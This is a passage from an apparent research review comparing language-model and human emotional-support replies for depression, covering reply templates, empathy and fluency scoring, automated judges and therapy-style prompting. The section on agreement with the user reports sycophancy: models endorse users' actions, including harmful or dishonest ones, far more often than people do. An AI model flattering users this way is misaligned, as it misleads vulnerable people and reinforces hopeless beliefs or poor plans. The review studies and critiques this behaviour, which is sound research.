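The labels are also imprecise. Turning one human coder's sequence of tactics into another's took 3.7 changes on average, in sequences of about 10.6 tactics. The wide brackets reduce the effect of this disagreement, since mistaking a paraphrase for a validation often doesn't change the match.

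The figure for Reddit commenters, 6.4%, is probably so low largely because of self-disclosure, another tactic that the template leaves out. In the second study, 68.2% of commenters mentioned their own experiences. The writers with a psychology background are a better comparison, and about 40% of their replies fit the template. The researchers acknowledge that some of these writers may have secretly used a chatbot, in which case the true human figure is lower.

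These findings do not prove that the template causes the high ratings. The researchers aimed to describe the replies, not to find the most effective order of tactics. An experiment that rearranged the same sentences or removed the validation would provide more direct evidence.

### Missing questions

In the first study, GPT-4 Turbo asked a question in 5.9% of its replies, Llama 3.1 in 10.9% and Qwen2.5 in about 1%. None of the model replies contained self-disclosure, while 17.2% of the human replies did. The lack of self-disclosure is easy to defend, since a model's claim to have had depression would be false.

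The lack of questions is a bigger problem when someone's description of their depression is still vague. Advice to open the curtains is harmless for someone with flu, but it could delay help for someone who has felt this way for months and is thinking about dying. Whether to wait, see a doctor or get help today depends on how long the feeling has lasted, whether anything still gives the person pleasure and whether they are safe.

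Questions also help people to feel heard. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) draw on earlier research to say that people feel heard when others validate their emotions, show understanding and encourage them to say more. They list unsolicited advice as one of the habits that work against this. By that standard, the template starts well but then gives advice without asking whether the person wants any. Reddit posters often want advice, which may be why raters there did not mind.

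The task itself discourages questions, because nobody will answer them. In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 322 real conversations in which users sought emotional support from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2. The models asked questions in 25% to 34% of their turns, compared with 42% for human supporters in a separate set of 50 conversations. The models therefore seem to ask more when a conversation can continue, but still less than people do. These are old models, and the two sets of conversations covered different problems.

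### Comparison with online communities

The template could come from the prompt, which asked the models to play a peer supporter. In *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries*, Saha, Jain and colleagues (2025) gave the models only the text of 24,114 posts from 55 mental health communities on Reddit, with no instructions. They compared the replies, mainly GPT-4 Turbo's, with 138,758 comments from community members. In a close reading of 50 posts, the model usually acknowledged the person's difficulties, then offered support and information, typically as a list of suggestions. Community members told their own stories and asked follow-up questions.

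An automated judge scored the model's replies 19% higher for empathy than the comments, a standardized mean difference of 0.63. The replies were also much more formal (0.97), and somewhat more analytical and less like storytelling (0.29). They used "I" and similar words 70% less often. A formula based on word and sentence length put their reading level at about eleven years of schooling, compared with seven for the comments. The formula does not measure comprehension, but long sentences may be hard to read for someone who is exhausted and cannot concentrate.

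The 19% needs some caution because a classifier trained on people's reactions to news stories scored the replies, and the human score for each post was an average over all its comments. There were nearly six comments per post, including follow-up remarks that the writer may not have meant as support. A clinical psychologist on the team also rated 100 of the model's replies from 1 to 5. They averaged 5.00 for factual accuracy but only 1.82 for emotional attunement and 2.64 for responsiveness to context, partly because of their formulaic phrasing. These ratings show that a reply can contain the wording a classifier counts as empathy and still strike a clinician as poorly attuned. They do not show that people did better, because the psychologist did not rate any community comments.

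### Is it just length?

Longer replies may seem to show more effort, and in several studies the models wrote much more than the people. In the comparison by Ayers and colleagues, the chatbot wrote four times as much as the physicians. In the study by Saha and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo's replies were also longer than the comments, and the researchers did not match the two for length. In the first study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, however, the models had no advantage in length.

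| Writer | Average words | Tactics per 100 words | Empathy rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a psychology background | 234 | 5.2 | 3.71 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 234 | 6.8 | 4.18 |
| Llama 3.1 | 147 | 7.1 | 4.14 |
| Qwen2.5 | 166 | 6.6 | 4.20 |

GPT-4 Turbo wrote exactly as much as the human writers on average, and the other two models wrote about a third less. All three still scored higher, so length cannot be the whole cause. Another possible cause is that the models switched between tactics more often, as the third column shows (average number of tactics divided by average number of words). This gave readers more acknowledgement and more suggestions in the same space.

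Length may still matter in some cases. In the study by Lee and colleagues, Mistral wrote the shortest replies (137 words) and had the lowest rating (3.74). But Llama 2's replies were rated no higher than GPT-4 Turbo's, though they were longer (219 words to 186). Lee and colleagues also point out that the chatbot in the physician study kept its lead even against only the longest physician replies.

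### Feeling empathy and expressing it

People with psychology degrees scored below a model, although they were writing as a close friend and trying to be empathic. This may be because people often feel empathy but fail to put it into words, as an experiment by Kumar and colleagues suggests. They asked 968 US adults to comfort a person simulated by GPT-4o who had, for example, lost a job or a parent. Each participant had three conversations of about four minutes, and an automated judge scored their messages.

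Afterwards, 87% of participants said they had shown quite a bit or very much understanding, but the judge found that only 9% had done so effectively. For encouraging the other person to say more, the figures were 74% and 18%. Participants who described themselves as empathic in a questionnaire did no better than others, and questionnaire scores explained at most 0.4% of the variation in the judge's scores.

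Some participants then received feedback on their messages from a model acting as a coach, and their overall scores rose by 0.98 standard deviations. They asked more questions, validated more and gave less advice, but their conversations did not get significantly longer, which is further evidence that wording matters apart from length. Individual gains varied a lot, and only 21.6% of the coached participants improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 2.9% of those without coaching.

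The coach and the judge used the same list of good and bad habits, so the participants were partly learning how to score well. To check the scores, Kumar and colleagues asked 150 other people to choose the more empathic of two conversations. They chose the higher-scoring one 93% of the time when the scores differed by ten points, 73% at five points and 51% at one point. The average gain from coaching was 2.9 points, so an outsider would often notice no difference. The person in trouble was simulated, so the experiment cannot show whether someone in real distress would have felt better understood.

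### Good practice or sameness

A dependable formula is useful if people often fail to express the empathy they feel. It is sensible to acknowledge a problem before trying to solve it, and a user who writes at three in the morning gets a reply worded as carefully as anyone else's. Good human support also follows patterns. Kumar and colleagues measured how far each message differed in meaning from the most similar message by another participant. The average was 0.35 to 0.38 for the best-scoring tenth of human conversations and 0.44 for conversations chosen at random.

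The models, which included the fairly recent GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, were far more uniform, at 0.18 to 0.20. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets many attempts by one model against single attempts by many people. A counsellor who answered the same person twenty times would probably repeat themselves too. But the result is realistic for users, since someone who confides in the same chatbot every night always gets replies from the same model.

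Gueorguieva and colleagues expect users to miss the pattern at first and notice it after several conversations. A fixed pattern can also be a sign that the reply ignores something about the user's situation. Validation given regardless of what the user says can become mere agreement.

Zhan and colleagues come closest to testing whether repetition puts people off. In their conversations, models reused a tactic from one turn in the next 50% to 56% of the time, compared with 27% for human supporters. Part of that gap may come from the models' longer turns. Two small Qwen models in the study used about 4.5 of the ten tactics per turn, while people used about 2. If tactics were chosen at random, those models would repeat one 45% of the time and people 20%.

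In 69 of the conversations, users also said whether they would use the chatbot again. They were less willing when it repeated its tactics more (correlation −0.29, P = .017). The other three measures of satisfaction showed the same pattern but were not statistically significant, and the one significant result would not remain so after correcting for four tests. Users who found a chatbot unhelpful for other reasons may also have had more repetitive conversations.

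Repetition is not unavoidable. Zhan and colleagues trained the two Qwen models with a reward for empathy plus a reward for changing tactics:

D = Σ_k Q_k log(Q_k / P_k)

Q_k is the share of tactic k in the new reply and P_k its share in the previous one, so D is zero when the mix stays the same and grows as it changes. In the larger model, the chance of repeating a tactic fell from 57% to 42%, and an automated judge's score for encouraging the user to say more rose from 1.64 to 4.86 out of 5. Most of that gain came from the empathy reward, which alone raised the score to 4.85 but also raised the chance of repeating a tactic to 67%. The models answered fixed transcripts, so no user experienced the difference.

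Studies that followed users for weeks found little evidence that chatbots soon seem less empathic. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), people who used chatbots for social and emotional purposes came to rate their empathy about 35% higher. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), 19 people used a support chatbot for 14 days and rated its guidance as more helpful over time, although repetitive advice was a problem. That chatbot remembered earlier sessions and chose between several strategies, so it was probably less formulaic than a general-purpose one.

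Drop-outs may make such results look better than they are. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes a six-week study of an exercise-coaching chatbot in which participants' opinions improved modestly with repeated use, but 18 participants left before the end, perhaps including some who were bored. By contrast, Croes and Antheunis (2021, summarised in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, 2025) found, before ChatGPT was released, that people liked a chatbot less and told it less about themselves over seven short chats in three weeks. None of these studies gave some users templated replies and others varied ones for several weeks, so whether users tire of the template itself remains untested.

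## What fluency and empathy scores can and cannot show

The comparisons so far rely on ratings, and what a rating measures depends on the scale and on who or what applies it. The simplest scales measure fluency.

### How researchers score fluency

Human raters usually score fluency with a brief question or scale. Empathetic Dialogues, a widely used rating framework, has two questions: "Were the responses easy to understand? Did the language seem accurate?" *PsyEval* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early set of mental health tests for language models, used three grades. A reply got 3 if almost none of it contained grammatical errors or unnatural repetition, 2 if less than half did, and 1 if more than half did. A rater could apply this scale without reading the message the reply answered.

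Researchers can also score text automatically by counting the words it shares with a reference answer written by a person. The best-known measure of this kind is BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002 for machine translation. A simple version is:

BLEU-2 = B × √(p₁ × p₂)

Here p₁ is the share of the reply's words that also occur in the reference, and p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences. B is 1, or lower if the reply is shorter than the reference. The usual version includes sequences of up to four words.

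Suppose someone writes, "My depression started in spring and it's never going to get better." The reference answer, from a counsellor, is "It makes sense that you feel hopeless, but this can get better." The table shows how two invented replies score against it.

| Reply | Fluency (1 to 3) | Shared words | Shared pairs | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It makes sense that you feel hopeless, and this won't get better. | 3 | 10 of 12 | 7 of 11 | 0.73 |
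| I can hear how hopeless things seem, though depression often lifts with treatment. | 3 | 2 of 13 | 0 of 12 | 0 |

Both replies are fluent. The first endorses the hopeless belief but gets a high BLEU score because it copies most of the counsellor's wording. The second is much closer to what the counsellor meant but scores zero. Word overlap is more informative for translations, because a sentence has a limited number of good translations, while there are many more good ways to comfort someone.

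Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) share BN and colleagues' caution about such measures. In *CounselBench*, they consider them poor at capturing whether a reply is specific or safe. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health* (2025) mentions an earlier study in which students rated a specially trained model on helpfulness, fluency, relevance and logic, but not on any particular therapeutic skill.

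### Fluent replies with less empathy

For the emotional support part of *PsyEval*, Jin and colleagues took 100 questions from a Chinese mental health website and had models answer them as a psychologist would. The prompt asked for empathy and listed the support strategies to use. Human raters then compared six of the better models with the site's counsellors on 60 questions. They rated empathy on the three parts of EPITOME, here graded from 1 to 3.

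| Writer | Fluency | Coherence | Emotional reactions | Interpretations | Explorations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counsellors | 2.93 | 2.83 | 2.12 | 1.96 | 1.53 |
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 2.82 | 1.70 | 1.69 | 1.29 |
| GPT-3.5 (long-context version) | 2.98 | 2.87 | 1.83 | 1.80 | 1.32 |
| Chinese-Alpaca2 | 2.68 | 2.70 | 1.48 | 1.44 | 1.27 |

The GPT models matched the counsellors on fluency and coherence but scored lower on all three parts of empathy. Their fluency scores were all so close to the maximum of 3 that the scale could not distinguish one good writer from another. It could still identify broken models, such as some small ones trained specifically for medicine or mental health, which scored about 1.5 because they often produced empty or repetitive answers.

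BLEU was a poor guide even to fluency. Chinese-Alpaca2 had the second-highest BLEU score of all twelve models, ahead of GPT-4, but human raters placed it last of the six models they rated for fluency and for every part of empathy.

These results seem to contradict the blinded comparisons in which GPT-4 outscored human helpers. The rubric may explain part of the difference. A reply could earn the top grade for interpretations by describing a similar experience of the writer's own, as in the example of a counsellor who also has anxiety attacks, and models rarely describe such experiences. Raters in most of the blinded comparisons instead gave a single overall score for empathy, which a warm tone may raise more easily.

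A more recent study, *Breaking the Stigma! Unobtrusively Probe Symptoms in Depression Disorder Diagnosis Dialogue* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), also found a gap between fluency and empathy. The researchers built a system that asks tactfully about symptoms of depression and tested it on simulated patients. With ordinary instructions, GPT-4 scored 3.67 out of 5 for fluency but only 2.20 for empathy. With the researchers' strategies for questioning and empathy, it scored 4.01 and 3.33, so empathy improved about three times as much as fluency. GPT-4 also played the patients and scored the conversations, so the gap is more informative than the exact values.

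*CounselBench* also found that two models with similar scores for overall quality can differ in empathy scores. Li and colleagues had 100 mental health professionals rate answers to 100 questions from a public counselling forum, without telling them who or what had written the answers. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored almost the same for overall quality (3.28 and 3.26 out of 5) and for how well they fitted the answer to the person (3.46 and 3.50), but GPT-4 scored 3.37 for empathy and Gemini scored 2.76.

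Llama 3.3 scored highest for empathy, at 4.22, but raters flagged 14% of its evaluations for medical advice that only a licensed professional should give, twice GPT-4's 7%. The forum's therapists scored lowest for empathy, at 2.72, and were flagged most often, at 17%, so empathy scores did not reliably predict how often raters flagged such advice.

### Overlapping rubrics

Scores for fluency and empathy are hard to compare when their definitions overlap. On the scale used by Cao and colleagues, a fluent reply that deals only with symptoms of depression gets 3 for fluency. It must also share related experiences to get 4. The top score requires perfect fluency as well as "enhancing the therapeutic effectiveness of the conversation". A clear, naturally worded question about sleep could therefore lose two points for fluency.

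The rubric has separate scales for discreetness, empathy, coherence and fluency, but anecdotes or related experiences count towards high marks on all four, so one story could raise every score. This overlap probably narrowed the gap between GPT-4's fluency and empathy scores, since GPT-4 would have scored close to 5 on a fluency scale that covered only grammar and readability. The human raters in the same study used a different definition of fluency, a conversational and "non-robotic" style.

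Separate definitions don't guarantee separate judgements. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, tested this with the variance inflation factor:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

R² is the share of the variation in one score that the other scores predict. A variance inflation factor above 10 means that this share is more than 90%. For the experts' scores, the factor exceeded 10 on all three qualities in Empathetic Dialogues (empathy, relevance and fluency) and on eight of the nine questions in another framework, which has separate scales for whether a reply would make someone feel, for example, understood, validated, accepted or seen. The experts may have formed one general impression of each reply and recorded it several times.

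### Agreement between experts

Kumar and colleagues took 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. Three experts, a larger group of crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks) and three models answered 21 questions from four frameworks about them. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

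A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A gap of two points between raters counts four times as much as a gap of one. For five of the questions, the table compares the experts' middle rating with Gemini 2.5 Pro's and with the crowd's.

| What raters scored | Experts with each other | Experts with Gemini | Experts with crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
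| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.62 to 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Practical advice | 0.69 to 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Validating emotions | 0.25 to 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.35 to 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Fluency | 0.11 to 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

Experts agreed most about features they could point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. They agreed less about validation and least about fluency. The low figure for fluency may partly come from the formula for kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. When almost every text is fluent, raters would mostly agree by chance, so a few small differences can bring kappa close to zero.

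The professionals in *CounselBench* agreed more closely. Li and colleagues report values between 0.72 and 0.83 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, for everything except medical advice. One reason may be that the four answers to each question differed so much in quality. Raters can agree more easily on how to rank a brusque answer against a thoughtful one than on how to rank two thoughtful ones.

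Crowdworkers scored replies higher than the experts did on 18 of the 21 questions. One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts marked as dismissive. One crowdworker marked it as validating, and another as showing understanding. In 48% of the conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding.

The experts may have been wrong about how the person felt. In one of the four data sets, the people who had described their problems also rated the replies. On six of the nine questions, crowdworkers came closer to these recipients' ratings than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers and recipients may have agreed more because both were generous out of politeness. But an expert who applies a theory of good support measures something different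 from how the recipient felt, and this data set gives little reason to substitute one for the other.

### When automated judges agree with people

Researchers increasingly use automated judges because expert ratings are slow and expensive. Kumar and colleagues found a median kappa of 0.60 between Gemini and the experts, about the same as the 0.58 between experts and well above the 0.33 between experts and crowdworkers. Gemini also did best on roughly the same questions as the experts. It could reliably detect whether someone had asked a question, but not whether they had dismissed the other person's feelings, which matters more for a depressed user.

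Automated judges seem to do better with narrow questions. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) describes an earlier mental health study in which automated judges hardly agreed with people, perhaps because the study used a ten-point scale and very broad criteria. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, reports that automated judges often mistake surface features for substance, and that some describe flaws a text doesn't have.

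In *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) tested how well three language models judge replies to patients with suicidal thoughts. They used the SIRI-2, an inventory for training mental health workers. It contains 24 remarks by invented patients with depression and suicidal thoughts, each with two possible replies by a clinician. In summer 2024, the models rated all 48 replies from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate), and the researchers compared these ratings with those of a panel of suicide experts.

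The models' ratings correlated with the experts' at between 0.81 and 0.96, but the models rated 75% to 83% of the replies as more appropriate than the experts did. Both can be true because a correlation doesn't depend on the average level of the scores. If experts give five replies −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a model gives them −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the model scored every reply one point higher than the experts did.

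The study's own figures show how the two fit together. The difference between a model's rating and the experts' has an average, which is the bias, and a variance:

variance of the differences = σ_m² + σ_e² − 2rσ_mσ_e

Here σ_m and σ_e are the standard deviations of the model's and the experts' ratings, and r is the correlation between the two sets of ratings. When r is high, the differences vary little, so even a modest bias puts most of them above zero. The table shows how many replies each model would be expected to overrate, based on this formula and assuming normally distributed differences.

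| Model | Correlation | Average bias | Standard deviation of differences | Predicted share overrated | Actual share | SIRI-2 total (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.93 | +0.87 | 0.89 | 84% | 83% | 45.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | +0.61 | 0.73 | 80% | 81% | 36.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.81 | +0.73 | 1.30 | 71% | 75% | 54.5 |

The models did fairly well at this compared with people. The SIRI-2 total adds up the distances from the experts' ratings, so lower is better. Claude scored 36.7, better than the 41.0 that master's-level counsellors had reached after training in an earlier study. ChatGPT scored 45.4, about level with doctoral students in clinical psychology. The upward bias would still matter if a company used a model to screen replies, because with a pass mark of zero, a reply that the experts rated −0.5 would usually get through.

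The inventory also makes a high correlation easier to achieve, because it mixes clearly good replies with clearly bad ones. The experts' ratings had a standard deviation of 2.22. If it had been only 0.5, as it might be for replies from several polished chatbots, errors as large as ChatGPT's would reduce the correlation to about 0.5. Also, a model that can recognise a good reply may not be able to write one.

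Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, found the same upward bias in ordinary counselling. Three experts with psychiatric training and four automated judges scored replies to 1,000 messages on a scale from 1 to 5. The automated judges' empathy scores were 0.58 to 0.82 points higher than the experts'. Agreement on empathy, measured by intraclass correlation, was 0.84 to 0.91 in the version that ignores a constant gap like this one, but 0.29 to 0.50 in the version that counts it.

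The high figures describe how well the judges ranked nine models after averaging over all 1,000 messages. On single replies, the judges would be inaccurate even with their average bias subtracted. The typical error for empathy, calculated from the published errors for individual replies, would still be 0.85 to 0.9 points, almost a full step on the scale.

The judges were least reliable on safety, where reliability was only 0.26 to 0.69 even on the more lenient version of the measure. This was partly because the experts' average safety scores for the nine models all lay between 4.46 and 4.96, which left little difference to detect. But a safety check has to find the rare bad reply among many good ones. When Li and colleagues had nine models rate the answers in *CounselBench*, the models overrated model-written answers and missed safety problems that the professionals had noticed.

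Once people have checked an automated judge on a task, it is reasonable to use it for that task to count questions or pieces of advice, or to rank models on such features. Its scores are weak evidence that a particular reply to a depressed person is safe.

### Agreement with the user

Readers may also rate a reply highly because it takes the user's side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how often eleven models side with the user. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts about conflicts in which the community had decided the writer was in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts. An automated judge, which the researchers had checked against human judgments, marked whether each reply explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

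In the headline figure, models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. For requests for advice, the gap was 48 percentage points. People endorsed the action in 39% of replies that took a clear side, so models did so in about 87%, more than twice as often. A chart in The Decoder, a technology news site, shows gaps from 38 points for the least agreeable model to 55 for the most agreeable. The models also backed the writer in 51% of the Reddit conflicts and endorsed 47% of the harmful or dishonest acts.

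Most replies to the requests for advice took no explicit side, and the researchers left these out. The typical model took a side on about 885 of the 3,027 requests and openly endorsed the user's action in roughly a quarter of all replies. The researchers got similar results when they also counted implicit approval.

In experiments with 2,405 people, participants preferred the agreeable replies, even in live chats about their own conflicts. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), participants rated agreeable replies about 9% higher in quality. In the live chats, agreement also made participants surer that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Changing the tone from neutral to warm had no significant effect on either outcome, so the substance of the reply mattered more than its friendliness.

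Agreement could therefore also raise empathy ratings, although the experiments measured quality and trust, and concerned quarrels rather than depression. Few of the comparisons between models and human helpers recorded whether a reply agreed with the user. Some of the models' advantage may come from agreeing more often, but we can't tell how much from the existing data.

A good reply to this worry is that validating a feeling is different from endorsing a belief, and Cheng and colleagues counted only the endorsement of actions. Someone who writes, "I've stopped seeing my friends, they only put up with me," may well need to hear that this sounds lonely. Saying so validates the feeling without confirming that the friends dislike them. "They probably do find you hard work" would endorse the belief, and "Then it's best to keep your distance" would endorse the action.

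Taking a user's side is also harder to define when the user is depressed. Cheng and colleagues distinguish agreement with a person's statement from approval of the person. If a user says they did something wrong and a model answers that they did what was right for them, the model contradicts the statement but flatters the user. Depressed people are often harsh about themselves, so a flattering model might dispute a hopeless belief that a model agreeing with their literal statements would confirm. The 49% figure doesn't show whether a model will dispute or confirm such a belief.

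A single empathy score can miss whether a reply endorses a hopeless belief or an unhelpful plan, which may affect what a depressed person decides to do. "It makes sense that you feel hopeless, and this won't get better" can earn credit for acknowledging the feeling even though it endorses the belief. A user who wants to cancel their weekend plans and stay in bed may get warm approval for looking after themselves, when behavioural activation would encourage them to keep those plans. Raters in the study by Lamm and colleagues similarly complained that replies left avoidance unchallenged. Raters could detect the problem if they scored separately whether a reply acknowledges the feeling, whether it endorses the belief and whether it endorses the plan.

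## Experiments with psychotherapy-style prompts

In psychotherapy-style prompting, researchers tell a model to write an analysis of the person's state before replying, using the approach of a given school of therapy. Similarly, a therapist who hears "I ruin everything" will usually think about where the belief comes from before answering. The software can hide the analysis from the user, but it still influences the reply, as any earlier text does.

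Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, had worked well for arithmetic and logic. In *Chain of Empathy*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) adapted it for emotional support, with separate prompts for four therapies.

### Chain of Empathy

Under each prompt, the model first identifies a word that shows the person's emotion and then circumstances that may explain it. The remaining steps depend on the therapy. The cognitive behavioural prompt directs the model to negative patterns of thinking and to other ways of seeing the situation. It defines five negative patterns, including self-blame and overgeneralization (drawing a broad conclusion from one event). Person-centred therapists try to listen without judging or directing, and under that prompt the model considers how the person sees themselves. The other two prompts concern regulating emotions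 (dialectical behaviour therapy) and unmet needs (reality therapy).

The table works through an invented message: "I've been depressed since I lost my job. I ruin everything."

| Step | Cognitive behavioural version | Person-centred version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Depressed | Depressed |
| Circumstances | The lost job | The lost job |
| Analysis | "I ruin everything" is a broad conclusion from one event, and it puts all the blame on the person | The person has come to see themselves as someone who ruins things |
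| Reply | "Losing your job sounds like a real blow, and I can see why you blame yourself. What happened? Was any of it out of your hands?" | "It sounds as if this has changed how you see yourself, as well as what you do all day. What has that been like?" |

The first reply starts to test the belief, while the second focuses on the feeling. Both avoid endorsing the belief, but they don't check whether the person is safe because neither prompt includes that instruction. The cognitive behavioural version also relies on the thought being distorted, but someone who lost several jobs through the same mistake may be describing a real problem.

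*Enhancing Empathic Reasoning of Large Language Models Based on Psychotherapy Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the test. The researchers used a GPT-3.5 model and 1,480 Reddit exchanges, each labelled with one of EPITOME's three kinds of empathy. For each post, the model wrote a reply and named the kind of empathy that suited the post best. Its choice matched the human reply's label 34.0% of the time without the reasoning step and 31.9% to 33.6% with it, about what guessing would achieve. The label records what one Reddit user did, which wasn't necessarily the best response, so the low accuracy doesn't show that the model's replies were bad.

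The prompts did change which kind of empathy the model chose. The published precision and recall figures imply roughly these shares:

| Prompt | Emotional reactions | Interpretations | Explorations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning step | 13% | 0% | 87% |
| Cognitive behavioural | 12% | 30% | 58% |
| Person-centred | 21% | 2% | 78% |

Lee and colleagues describe the cognitive behavioural choices as the most balanced. But balance is not obviously an improvement, because a vague message about depression may call mainly for explorations. The shares also measure how the model classified the posts, not how a reader would classify its replies.

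An automatic filter first removed outputs with technical faults or no clear reasoning, such as one that contained the placeholder "{emotion}" instead of an emotion. Only 41% to 44% of the cognitive behavioural outputs passed. Two evaluators with undergraduate training in psychology then made two further checks on samples of the remaining written analyses. About a third of the cognitive behavioural outputs and half of the person-centred ones would have survived all the checks. In one failure, someone wrote that they were crying and really depressed because they missed their mother, and the model labelled this overgeneralization. Nobody measured how empathic readers found the replies.

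*Investigating the Effects of Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought on Empathetic Dialogue Generation* (Lee et al., 2023) found that the general instruction "Let's think step by step" did not sufficiently improve empathetic reasoning. An instruction to take the other person's perspective worked better, with a 21% improvement in identifying emotions and 7% in identifying intentions.

### Prompts judged by the people who used them

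In *LLM-empowered Chatbots for Psychiatrist and Patient Simulation*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) worked with seven psychiatrists to write prompts that made ChatGPT act as a psychiatrist conducting a diagnostic interview for depression. They had people with depression talk to the chatbots. With the first prompt, the chatbot asked about almost every symptom at once, while with the second it asked one question at a time but moved on to the next whatever the patient said.

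For the final version, the researchers told the model to show empathy and ask follow-up questions, and gave it examples of both. Without the examples, it tended to express empathy with stock phrases such as "thank you very much for your answer".

Fourteen people aged 18 to 31, ranging from healthy to severely depressed, talked to several chatbots in random order and rated each from 1 to 4. The table compares the full prompt with two shortened versions.

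| Measure | Full prompt | Without empathy instructions | Without the list of symptoms to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 3.36 | 3.00 | 3.43 |
| Engagement | 2.50 | 3.21 | 2.86 |
| Expertise | 2.93 | 3.00 | 3.71 |
| Relevant symptom areas covered | 58.9% | 66.1% | 38.1% |
| Severity of depression judged correctly | 36.4% | 18.2% | 55.6% |

Users rated the chatbot as more empathic when it had the empathy instructions, but they were less keen to keep talking to it and wrote shorter messages, averaging 8.7 words or characters compared with 10.3. The researchers read the conversations and found that the chatbot with the full prompt often repeated phrases like "I understand your feelings", which made it seem scripted. The version without the symptom list had the same empathy instructions but scored well on most measures, so the problem may be combining sympathy with a long checklist.

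That version covered the fewest symptoms, which is a serious weakness in a diagnostic interview. It was more accurate on severity, but this is weak evidence in its favour because the percentages match only 5 correct out of 9, compared with 4 out of 11 and 2 out of 11 for the other versions. One appendix prints the wrong prompt for the version without empathy instructions, but the chatbots' behaviour fits the labels in the main text.

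*Large Language Model-Powered Conversational Agent Delivering Problem-Solving Therapy (PST) for Family Caregivers* (Wang, Carrington and colleagues, 2025) compared four versions of a chatbot for people looking after a relative. Problem-solving therapy helps people define a practical problem and work out steps to deal with it. The first version used this therapy alone. The second added motivational interviewing, and the third also had instructions for tracing the events, thoughts and feelings that lead up to a problem. These three versions ran on GPT-4o. The fourth resembled the third but ran on Llama 3.

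Each of 28 caregivers talked to every version about their own life for at least eight turns, then rated it from 0 to 2 on each of the three parts of EPITOME. Total empathy scores averaged 4.79, 5.00, 4.82 and 5.21 out of 6, and the differences were not statistically significant (P = .425). The versions also did not differ significantly on a 40-point scale of the working relationship between client and therapist, averaging 29.6 to 32.5.

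An automatic classifier did find significant differences, but they didn't match the caregivers' scores. For explorations, or drawing people out, it rated the third version highest (1.24) and the fourth lowest (0.74), whereas the caregivers rated the fourth highest (1.77) and gave the third 1.46. The classifier came from work on single replies to online posts, so it may not have suited longer conversations.

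The fourth version's slight lead can't be attributed to its prompt because the underlying model changed too. It also wrote 133 words per turn, twice as many as the second version, although length did not correlate significantly with empathy scores. Every version used problem-solving therapy, so the experiment can't show whether the therapy itself made a difference.

Some caregivers were disappointed that the conversation ended without any advice. The researchers had also excluded five people for not following the instructions, for instance by repeatedly asking for resources without first describing a problem. A chatbot that asks questions before giving advice would probably annoy these users the most.

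### Training compared with prompting

A prompt leaves the model unchanged, whereas fine-tuning trains it further on chosen examples and so changes how it scores every word. Several projects that began with the idea behind Chain of Empathy have moved to fine-tuning, which makes it harder to tell whether the therapy-style reasoning or the extra training caused any improvement.

Chen, Ming and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed Chain-of-Psychotherapies for Emotional Support Chatbot*, built a system called PsyMix from 300 real counselling dialogues in Chinese. They had ChatGPT write an analysis to accompany each counsellor's reply, from the viewpoint of cognitive behavioural, person-centred or solution-focused therapy. They then trained a seven-billion-parameter model to produce both the analysis and the reply. Sixteen volunteers read dialogues from start to finish and scored possible replies to each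 message from 1 to 5, based on how comfortable they felt and how much they wanted to continue.

| Writer | Average score | Average length | Replies scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, told to act as a counsellor | 2.73 | 47.1 | 33.9% |
| Model trained on the dialogues alone | 2.81 | 14.6 | 32.1% |
| Model trained with analyses from one therapy | 2.96 to 3.04 | 24.9 to 25.7 | 37.5% to 38.6% |
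| PsyMix (all three therapies) | 3.12 | 26.0 | 40.8% |
| Human counsellors | 3.58 | 25.7 | 55.5% |

The fairest test of the analyses compares the two models trained on the same dialogues, and PsyMix scored 0.31 higher than the model without analyses. PsyMix's replies were also nearly twice as long, and the other model often wrote very little, so length may explain part of the gain. Mixing three therapies instead of using the best single one added only 0.08.

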